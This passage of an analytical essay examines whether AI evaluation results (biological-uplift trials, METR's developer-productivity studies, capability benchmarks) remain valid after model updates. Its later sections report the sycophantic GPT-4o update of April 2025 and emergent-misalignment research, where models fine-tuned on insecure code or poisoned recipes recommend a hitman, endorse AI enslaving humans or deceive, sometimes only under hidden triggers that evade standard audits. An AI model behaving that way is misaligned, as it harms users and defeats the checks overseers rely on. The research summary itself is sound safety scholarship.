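Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tried to separate these explanations by examining the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. The researchers, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, looked closely at one core task, in which participants had to work out a plan on the computer before doing anything by hand. The original data made manual skill look like the main obstacle, because 56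 of the 60 people with model access who got as far as requesting materials had requested the right ones, but only 12 went on to succeed. However, many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and the notebooks showed that only 29 people were following a workable plan in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate implied by the original count.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered and handle poorly written questions much better. If all 60 people had had a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is generous, because people who arrived at a workable plan were probably more capable in other ways too, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed at the bench anyway. It also covers only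 one task. Still, it gives a specific reason to think part of the 2025 result is out of date.

Manual skill also mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture than those who used them less, and the model group's belief that the models were helping fell during the trial. None of this evidence comes from a randomised comparison, so it cannot show how much a better model would help, but it suggests that better advice alone would be unlikely to get most novices through all three core tasks.

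The tools have changed too. Participants in 2025 mostly asked questions and read the answers, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, AI agents can increasingly carry out some biological design work on their own. An agent that does the computer work removes some of the steps at which a novice could misunderstand good advice. Hong and colleagues wrote that their result may not apply once developers build additional tools around the models.

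Even after these changes, researchers can reuse the trial's task designs, its success criteria, and its step-by-step measure of progress, which picked up differences that the completion rates missed. They also have an estimate of how well novices do without AI, which was a major point of disagreement before the trial, according to an essay by one of its senior authors (METR, 2026). If a later trial finds an uplift of, for example, 15 percentage points, policymakers will have something to compare it with.

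Giving a new model to a new group and comparing its members with the internet group of 2025 would save money, but without random assignment, differences in recruitment or teaching could be mistaken for uplift. The old estimate is also imprecise, because five successes among 76 people are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate from about 2% to 15%. If 13% of the new group succeeded, the model might have doubled their chances or not improved them at all.

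The signs of modest help in 2025 are more likely to hold for a stronger model than the upper limit of 2.62 is, though developers would most like to reuse the upper limit.

### Repeated trials in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has run uplift trials on several successive Claude models. Vaccaro and colleagues collected the uplift ratios from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, up to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

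| System card | Task | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | Planning how to acquire biological weapons | 2.1 | – | – | – |
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Same description | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.5 | – |
| Opus 4.5 | Reconstructing a virus | 1.32 | – | 1.82 | 1.97 |

In the two later system cards, Anthropic reported figures for older models beside those for the new ones. The 2.5 for Opus 4 is about a fifth higher than the 2.1 reported for Sonnet 3.7 in its own card, but two-thirds higher than the 1.5 reported for Sonnet 3.7 in the Opus 4 card. If Anthropic tested the same version of Sonnet 3.7 both times, the drop from 2.1 to 1.5 must come from the participants, the grading, the details of the task or chance. A developer that reuses an old model's figure and measures only the new model cannot tell whether a difference comes from the model or from these other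 factors.

The table also shows that the ratio depends strongly on the task. Opus 4 has a ratio of 2.5 on one task and 1.82 on the other. Neither can be compared with the 1.42 from the wet-lab trial, because Anthropic's ratios compare scores and the trial's ratio compares chances of success.

On virus reconstruction, the ratio for Opus 4.5 is only 8% higher than for Opus 4. That might mean uplift was levelling off, but Vaccaro and colleagues found no sample size or study design for this trial, so readers can't judge how much of the difference is noise. They also can't tell whether the figures for the older models came from new participants or earlier ones. The Anthropic biology trials for which Vaccaro and colleagues did find numbers were small, with eight people per condition in one and ten in another. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that developers' reports often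 leave study details unclear, including whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did intensive planning.

Repeating a small trial on each major model is better than citing the previous trial, provided the new trial includes the older model. It shows roughly whether uplift is rising or falling. But a series of small trials can easily miss a steady rise, because each model may be too close to the one before it for the difference to be significant. Developers would do better to compare each new model with a fixed early one, such as Sonnet 3.7 here, than only with its predecessor.

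### From precautionary classification to benchmark rule

A developer can also avoid measuring uplift by assuming that it is high. In its notes on biological risk, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) lists Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think as models whose developers did something like this. Each developer decided as a precaution that its model might have reached the company's threshold for dangerous biological help, and put the corresponding safeguards in place.

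METR wrote the draft from the perspective of an imaginary developer and does not necessarily consider it ideal. The draft defines a risk tier for models that can give expert-level, interactive guidance which significantly raises a non-expert's chance of obtaining or using a chemical or biological weapon able to kill more than 100 people. Since nobody can test that directly, the developer presumes that a new model belongs in the tier if it performs about as well as those three models on proxy benchmarks for biological risk, unless other evidence, such as a wet-lab uplift study, indicates otherwise.

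Under this rule, a precautionary classification passes from one model to the next. A successor to Opus 4 will normally score at least as well on the benchmarks, so its developer would keep the safeguards without a new trial. This tier's safeguards include identity checks for users who want advanced chemical and biological help, monitoring for misuse, filters on requests and answers, and a ban on releasing the model's weights. METR states in the same document that benchmark scores do not map clearly to real-world harm. That would be a serious objection if the rule were meant as a measurement, but the rule is much easier to defend as a way of deciding who has to produce evidence.

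One argument for keeping a precaution in place is that building one takes time. In its later essay, METR points out that the filters developers use against biological misuse probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a developer that waits for a trial to show danger may not have them ready. Using them early also lets the developer improve them. However, the precaution burdens legitimate users, especially scientists whose questions a filter wrongly blocks, until someone produces evidence that justifies lifting it.

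The wet-lab trial is the kind of evidence METR's rule describes, and it covered Opus 4 among other models. But it would be hard to justify moving even Opus 4 out of the tier based on this trial, because METR does not say how large an increase counts as significant and the trial could not rule out a doubling. According to METR's essay, the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. That is a reasonable response to a surprising null result, but removing a safeguard takes more evidence than lowering an estimate. The case for removal is weaker still for a 2026 model, because the developer would be using the absence of a clear effect in old models to override a presumption based on the new model's own scores.

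METR also allows benchmarks to serve as a bridging test that supports a reassuring conclusion, under stricter conditions. A developer may treat a new model as similarly safe to one already assessed if the new model scores no higher on suitable benchmarks, apart from negligible error or small increases that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also find no materially different ways the new model could cause harm, and no other change that could foreseeably increase the risk.

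### How closely a benchmark must track uplift

Vaccaro and colleagues make the most explicit proposal for such a bridge, an equation that predicts uplift from benchmark scores and is fitted to trials on older models:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is the weight that best fits the old trials. For a minor new version, a developer would enter its scores into the formula to get the predicted uplift.

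How useful the prediction is depends on how strongly scores and uplift correlate across models. Vaccaro and colleagues give no minimum for this correlation, but they do propose one for a related step, predicting uplift on a dangerous task from uplift on a safe one. In their main text, they suggest, as an example, an R² above 0.25, meaning that the safe task accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in the dangerous one. In their appendix, they recommend a correlation of 0.25, which is a much weaker requirement. R² is the square of the correlation, so an R² of 0.25 needs a correlation of 0.5, while a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

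Neither would be enough to carry over a safety result. The nine ratios in the survey have a standard deviation of about 0.5, which is only a rough guide to scale because they come from different tasks. Suppose, though, that uplift across models follows a bell curve with that standard deviation, and that the equation predicts a ratio of 1.7 for a new version.

| Correlation between predicted and actual uplift | Reduction in uncertainty | 95% range around a prediction of 1.7 |
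|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.7 to 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 3% | 0.75 to 2.65 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 0.85 to 2.55 |
| 0.9 | 56% | 1.3 to 2.1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the developer knows little more than it would without a benchmark. Halving the uncertainty would require a correlation of about 0.87. Real predictions would be less certain than the table suggests, because the table treats the weights as known exactly, and a developer would have to estimate them from a handful of trials. Adding benchmarks may help less than expected, since scores in different fields tend to rise together and so provide much of the same information.

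A high correlation among old models might not hold for a new one, because the new model is usually the most capable so far and therefore outside the range that the equation was fitted to. Within that range, better answers may have made little difference because novices were failing for other reasons. Once a model can avoid the errors that Rodriguez and colleagues found, or do the computer work itself, the same increase in score might bring a much larger increase in uplift. The increase in uplift could also be much smaller, if manual skill becomes the only remaining obstacle. The weights from the old trials would not show which is happening.

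Benchmarks also become less useful for predicting a new model's uplift from earlier trials when models approach the maximum score. If each additional point on a 100-point test has gone with an increase of 0.02 in the uplift ratio, a model that rises from 60 to 80 points would have a predicted increase of 0.4. A later model that rises from 97 to 98 would have a predicted increase of only 0.02, even if it were much more capable, because the test has no harder questions left. The developer could therefore underestimate the later model's uplift.

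High scores undermine some uses of a benchmark more than others. Developers used to rule out biological risk by showing that a model did worse than experts. METR says this argument no longer works on most biology benchmarks and notes that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Comparing a new model with an already assessed one fails more dangerously, because two models with nearly perfect scores look equally safe even if one is far more capable. Presuming high risk still works, since a model with a top score stays in the stricter tier, but the benchmark no longer distinguishes between models in that tier.

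In an essay, METR proposes running biology trials about every six months and using them to validate the benchmarks that developers run on each model between trials. It accepts that a full trial for every release is not feasible. The 2025 trial required more than a year of dedicated work from a team of four. METR thinks money is the smaller obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known set of biology questions.

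The proposal only makes sense where a developer can correct a mistake. If a trial finds more uplift than the benchmarks had suggested, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards, though it will have accepted a higher risk for a few months. It cannot do that once people have downloaded the model's weights. Two trials a year would also be slow to provide data for an equation like Vaccaro and colleagues', so for some years the trials would mainly catch large errors in what developers had inferred from benchmarks.

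### Changing models, comparison groups and users

Paskov and colleagues held their interviews in July and August 2025, while the wet-lab trial was under way, and two of the researchers worked on both projects. One of their experts thought that people often confuse how well people can use AI for a task now with how well they could use the same model after a few more years of practice. A trial measures current ability, but safety decisions usually depend on the later ability. A developer can therefore reuse a result wrongly as soon as the trial ends, even if the model hasn't changed, by treating it as a measure of what people could do with more practice.

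The interviewees' first concern about execution was that a model may change while a study is running. Paskov and colleagues note that if an update reaches some participants before others, it can spoil the comparison between groups, because people in the same group no longer receive the same treatment. If it reaches everyone at once, as in the wet-lab trial, the comparison may remain sound but describes a changing product. The proposed remedy is for developers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study, label versions and settings clearly, and let researchers return to old versions under controlled access. Access to old versions would be especially useful for reuse, because a later trial could then include the old model. That access depends on the developers' cooperation, and only one of the 16 interviewees worked for an AI company.

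The comparison group becomes outdated too. In the wet-lab trial, the researchers blocked the internet group from using every language model they knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. This gives a clear measure of what AI adds for people who have none, but it is less informative about how much risk a new release adds for someone who already has last year's models. Paskov and colleagues recommend that researchers state which tool or way of working the model is replacing, and suggest standard comparison conditions for common settings. A developer that wants its result to last would ideally include both a group with no AI, as a fixed reference point, and a group with an older, widely available model, to measure what a new release adds.

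Users' growing skill with AI is harder to account for. Researchers can test participants' skill, select for it, balance it between groups, train everyone beforehand or adjust for it in the analysis. Hong and colleagues chose training, but still suspected that their participants had not learned to get the most out of the models. Training everyone the same way also means the result applies to only one level of skill. To learn how quickly the result will become outdated, researchers would need to compare groups with different amounts of training, which nobody has yet tried at this scale in a wet lab.

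Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, turn many of these remedies into rules. They ask researchers to fix model versions and to state which people, tasks and settings a result applies to. However, their significance threshold for new causal claims would be risky in safety work. They set it at 0.005, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05, which protects against false discoveries but makes a trial more likely to miss real uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the threshold at 0.05 and ask for at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters. Their standard is better for a developer who means to carry a null result forward to a later model.

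Meeting it would take far larger trials. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have even an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the internet group's 6.6% success rate. METR suggests that adding another model is straightforward once participants are in place. That is true if the same people get the new model as one more option, but the trial then cannot show what the new model adds. Measuring that requires separate groups of participants for the old and new models.

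## METR's study of developer productivity and its repeat

Nobody seems to have repeated the wet-lab trial, but METR has measured the effect of AI on experienced programmers twice, in early 2025 and again from August of that year. The second estimates are in the opposite direction from the first, but METR doesn't trust their size, partly because AI tools had by then become so popular that some programmers refused to work without them.

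### The slowdown in early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe the original trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects (software whose code is public). The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. Because every developer worked in both conditions, a small group could produce a usable comparison.

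The developers earned $150 an hour and completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and agent, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers expressed the effect as a percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

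A negative S means AI saved time. After adjusting for each task's forecast difficulty, Becker and colleagues found an S of +19% (confidence interval +2% to +39%), so tasks took about a fifth longer with AI. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

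Becker and colleagues then examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the models lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, and the output was unreliable (developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions). Several of these depend on the setting, and the researchers warned that future models, or even better prompting of the existing ones, might still help the same developers.

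Paradis, Grey and colleagues ran a 2024 trial with 96 Google engineers and estimated that AI features shortened a complex task by about 21% (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). They cautioned that the effect might not hold for other tools or at other times. Anyone who applied their estimate to METR's developers a few months later would have predicted a speedup, but METR found a slowdown.

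### The second measurement

In August 2025, METR began repeating the study with the latest tools and a larger group. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* described the outcome the following February. Ten of the original 16 developers returned, and METR recruited 47 new ones from more varied projects, including smaller and newer ones. Together they contributed more than 800 tasks. METR again randomised individual tasks, but cut the pay to $50 an hour.

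| Group | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later estimates rules out a slowdown. The evidence that something changed between the studies is somewhat stronger. If these are the usual 95% intervals and the errors in the two studies are independent, a gap as large as the one between +19% and −18% would arise by chance about 2% of the time, and the gap between +19% and −4% about 3% of the time. This calculation is rough because some people took part in both studies, and it accounts only for random error.

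METR (2026) was more worried about systematic errors than random ones. More developers than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI, so the study was missing people who expected the most from AI. Of the developers who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

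If developers hold back some tasks, a study can miss a large effect even though the remaining tasks are assigned at random. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six. AI would cut the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the seven submitted tasks take 14 hours without AI and 13 with it, and the measured saving is only 7%.

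METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on how much AI sped these developers up, though it thinks the selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks. This assumes developers knew which tasks AI would speed up, and in the first trial their expectations were badly wrong on average. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the later data, gives METR's view some support. It estimated a 6% speedup overall and a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This suggests the expectations were somewhat informative, and that withholding such tasks probably did lower the estimate.

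Other problems undermined the comparison after METR had assigned the tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the longest tasks in one condition, the average time for that condition will be too short. Some developers worked to a different standard depending on whether they had AI. Others let an agent work on one task while they worked on another, which made it hard to measure how long either task took.

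### Which causes the design can separate

In both studies, METR randomly assigned tasks to an AI or a no-AI condition, but it could not randomly assign developers to early or late 2025. Each study therefore estimates the combined effect of the models, tools and habits its participants had at the time, and explaining the difference between the studies requires further assumptions.

Better models and better tools are the hardest causes to separate, because developers adopted them together. During 2025, many switched to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a programming task with little supervision. A returning developer might have saved time because the newer model made fewer mistakes, or because the new tool let the model run and test its own code. METR would have had to give some developers an old model in a new tool, or a new model in an old tool, to separate the two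 effects.

The users had also had more time to practise. In the first trial, 93% of the developers had used language models before, but only 44% had used Cursor. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of Cursor use, and developers with earlier Cursor experience were slowed down about as much as the others. Inexperience is therefore an unlikely explanation for the original slowdown, at least over that range. This finding may not apply to people who have spent months learning which tasks to give an agent and how to check its work.

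Developers who use AI regularly may also get less practice working without it. One developer in the second study compared working "the old fashioned way" to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If such developers have become slower at unaided work, S falls even if AI helps them no more than before. METR did not measure this effect, which would bias the result in the opposite direction from the missing tasks.

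The returning developers' results are most useful for assessing the remaining cause, the different sample. Their estimate is lower than the new recruits', so the new recruits cannot be responsible for the whole change. But the ten chose to return, and they might have been slowed down less than the other six in the first study. The fairest comparison would be between these ten developers' later result and their own earlier result, rather than the earlier average for all 16.

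Becker and colleagues had suggested that AI might help more on small, new projects. The second study included more of those, yet its newly recruited developers saved less time than the returning ones. By the same rough calculation as above, a gap of that size would arise by chance about a third of the time, so it isn't good evidence against the suggestion. The gap could also come from differences in which developers and tasks were missing from each group.

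METR itself introduced one difference between the studies by cutting developers' pay. It thinks developers and tasks were missing from the repeat mainly because expectations of AI had risen, but that the lower pay probably contributed. Keeping the old rate would have cost three times as much per hour, but it would have ruled out lower pay as an explanation.

### What the 2025 figure got wrong a year later

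A manager who relied on the 2025 trial in early 2026 would have expected programming work that takes 100 hours without AI to take 119 hours with it. The work would have taken returning developers 82 hours and new ones 96, according to the second study's central estimates, and perhaps less if METR is right about the missing tasks. The manager would probably have been wrong about the direction of the effect, and would have had no reliable figure to use instead.

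Journalists continued to cite the slowdown after the tools had changed. In January 2026, Fortune featured the experiment in *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* (Rogelberg, 2026). IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports that some developers took 19% longer with AI. It omits which models they used and how well they knew their projects. Both accounts are accurate as history, but a reader who takes them as descriptions of current tools is reusing the result without the conditions needed to judge whether it still applies.

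Readers have made the opposite mistake with the second study. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, describes posts that presented it as proof of an 18% productivity boost. That figure comes from ten developers, and its interval includes a slowdown. It also measures time saved, and taking 18% less time would mean finishing about 22% more work per hour if the work were otherwise the same. Anyone who replaced the old headline number with this one would still be claiming far more than METR did. METR called its data only very weak evidence for the size of the improvement, and based its belief that developers had become faster partly on conversations with them.

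The first trial showed that people can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. That finding has held up better than the trial's estimate of a 19% slowdown, but the size of the error is also hard to reuse. In 2025, the developers believed they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed when they were working at about 0.84 times, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had changed the value of their work, and reported a median increase to between 1.4 and 2 times (METR, 2026). Dividing by 1.5 would turn that into anything from a 7% loss to a 33% gain. But nobody has shown that the old error still applies, and the survey asked about value instead of speed.

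The difference between gains in speed and gains in value grows as people change which tasks they do. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive chart that would not have been worth building by hand. AI saves much of the time the chart would have taken unaided, but the chart may be worth little. METR therefore distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before, uplift on the tasks they do now, and uplift in the value of their work. A repeat that uses only old tasks stays comparable with the earlier trial but becomes less representative of current work.

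### Measuring uplift without an AI-free group

In the wet-lab trial, Hong and colleagues could keep novices away from language models for eight weeks. Professional programmers are more used to working with AI and lose more by giving it up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a survey that asked the company's own researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These are hypothetical answers from people whose employer sells such agents, but they suggest that a group working without AI would be very expensive to recruit at a leading AI company.

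METR has considered several changes to the design. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to accept being assigned to work without AI. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would remove much of the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but it would deter more people from taking part and make the trial less sensitive. Giving everyone the same task would stop participants from choosing what to submit, but it would make the trial less realistic.

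Observational studies don't require taking anyone's tools away, but they still need a comparison group. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, comparing changes at firms that had adopted them with changes at firms that had not yet. They found that coding activity rose more than finished software did, because code review became a bottleneck. According to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026), 95% of the firms had adopted agents by March 2026, when the data end. A study extending this work to later models would have only about 36 firms without agents to use for comparison, and those would probably be unusual in other ways.

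METR studies programmers partly to learn whether AI is speeding up AI research, so the lack of a clean comparison matters for safety. A reader who still relied on the 2025 slowdown might conclude that AI isn't speeding it up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. That evidence included benchmark trends, interviews and staff surveys, according to extracts quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities about twice as fast as before October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with significant uncertainty, and called the staff's reports of their own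 uplift hard to interpret.

METR's latest design drops the AI-free condition and compares two models. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study that METR presents as an unpolished note, randomly assigned participants to either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times. METR counted only active human time, which avoids the problem of developers doing something else while an agent works.

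Both groups worked on the same task, so differences in task choice or a general rise in users' skill cannot explain the gap, although people may still have more experience with one model than the other. The pilot isolates the effect of a newer model much better than a comparison between METR's two earlier studies. But it covers only one narrow task with an easily measured result. The 1.8 is also relative to Opus 4.6, so it cannot update the 2025 figure, which is relative to working without AI. Researchers could run a similar trial for each new model and multiply the ratios to track progress from Opus 4.6 onwards, though errors would accumulate at every step. They would still need at least one trial in which people do the task without AI to express the total as uplift over unaided work.

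## Training updates and tool changes that altered behaviour or scores

The models, tools, habits and participants all changed between METR's two productivity studies, so readers had good reason to suspect that the old figure was out of date. It is harder to tell when a smaller change has made a result out of date. In 2025, OpenAI adjusted the training of a model that was already in use and had to withdraw the new version within days. Researchers have also made models misbehave on unrelated topics by fine-tuning them on one narrow task. Even without training, a different harness or scoring rule can greatly change a model's results.

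### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing its name. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account.

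OpenAI had already made several updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. For each update, it tests many small training adjustments separately, combines them in one model and evaluates that model before release. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI uses several reward signals to rate the model's responses.

The April version included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not report retraining the model with each change left out in turn, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

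The new version generally scored well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release were mostly about direct harm by malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and its published principles for model behaviour discourage it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers instead.

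The trial with users had a weakness that any bridging test could share. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the new version to earn thumbs-up ratings. Flattery that raised the reward in training would probably also raise the score in the trial. To find out whether a training change has done harm, a developer needs at least one measure that the training did not optimise.

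OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. After monitoring early use for two days, it changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday, April 27, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version for all users, which took about 24 hours. It has since said that it will treat problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is imperfect measurements or testers' impressions.

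Earlier findings about how GPT-4o responded to distressed or mistaken users did not hold for the April version. If a study had found that the model gently corrected people's false beliefs, a developer could not have relied on that finding while the April version was in use. Earlier mathematics and coding results probably still held, since OpenAI had retested those abilities and seen no problem. The behavioural findings became usable again once OpenAI restored the version they described. But a researcher who had recorded only the name "GPT-4o" could not tell which version had produced a conversation from the week of the update.

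### Narrow fine-tuning and unrelated behaviour

OpenAI had changed how its model learned from users' reactions, so it is not very surprising that the model treated users differently afterwards. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection to the training data.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic programming tasks in which a user asked for help and the response was code with a security flaw, without any warning or comment. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. On questions unrelated to programming, it also suggested a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband and claimed that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. On eight open-ended questions, a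 language model acting as judge rated 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers as misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. The rate for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

They also trained three kinds of comparison model:

- Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, so the effect did not come from fine-tuning on code as such.
- Models trained on the same insecure code did not either, if the user in each example had asked for it, perhaps for a class on security. Betley and colleagues concluded that the intent implied by the examples mattered more than the code.
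- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but they did not show the same broad misalignment.

The insecure-code models typically still refused openly harmful requests. A developer that used refusals as its bridging test might therefore have seen little change in a model that recommended murder to people asking for marriage advice.

Later work has made the effect look less general. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original researchers chose the eight questions after seeing which answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models with 240 new prompts. They trained each model on insecure code twice, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. Only two of the 12 became significantly more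 misaligned in both runs than copies trained on secure code, and both of those models have more than 200 billion weights.

Two training runs of Llama 3.1 70B used the same data and settings, but the extra misalignment was 2.06 points on a ten-point scale in one and 0.99 points in the other. The 0.99-point result was not statistically significant. Because results can vary this much by chance, a developer cannot assume that a training recipe that did no harm once will do none the next time.

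Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early prevents misalignment. Betley and colleagues doubted it, because the Qwen model they followed through training did not acquire coding skill and misalignment in clearly separate stages. Schreiber and Goldstein found that in five of seven affected runs, the model had learned at least 90% of the task before any misalignment was detectable. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points to an appendix of their paper, in which early stopping removed the misalignment from one model but only suppressed its expression in another.

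Apparent fixes for misalignment need the same scrutiny. In experiments for *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few examples of good behaviour seemed to make misaligned models safe again almost immediately. The researchers later found that this was largely due to differences in the length of the training responses. When they evened out the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

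Standard questions can miss the misalignment altogether, which is the most troubling finding for reuse. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When its standing instructions were to put each answer into a code template, the rate rose to 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code. Training on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour after the insecure code did not reliably remove the effect.

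The trigger can be an innocuous topic. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting model never gave a misaligned answer to a user who was bored on a road trip, but did so 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. An auditor who never mentioned fish could easily miss this, even if the model couldn't tell it was being tested.

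Dubiński and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original study, also qualified one of its comparisons. They trained GPT-4.1 on examples in which users requested insecure code for teaching, and the model became misaligned when test prompts contained cues from the training prompts. The original finding of no misalignment had depended on the choice of test questions.

### Why stable capability scores say little about propensities

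The model trained on fish recipes did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness. This is plausible because a small amount of fine-tuning can change when GPT-4o uses its abilities without adding or removing any. The original model could already write both secure and insecure code, as well as a villain's dialogue for a story.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured both sides in eight open models, which they fine-tuned on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They tested capability with science questions, mathematics problems and instructions to follow. They also tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, leaving out questions on the topic of the fine-tuning. For each behaviour they calculated a shift:

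Δ = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the model now shows the behaviour in every response counted. The division is there because a behaviour that is already common has less room to increase.

| Model | Change in capability score (percentage points) | Average shift across behaviours | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | −6.7 | 0.565 | 0.641 |
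| Llama-3.3-70B | −1.7 | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +1.3 | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −5.9 | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.6 | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.3 | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +0.2 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

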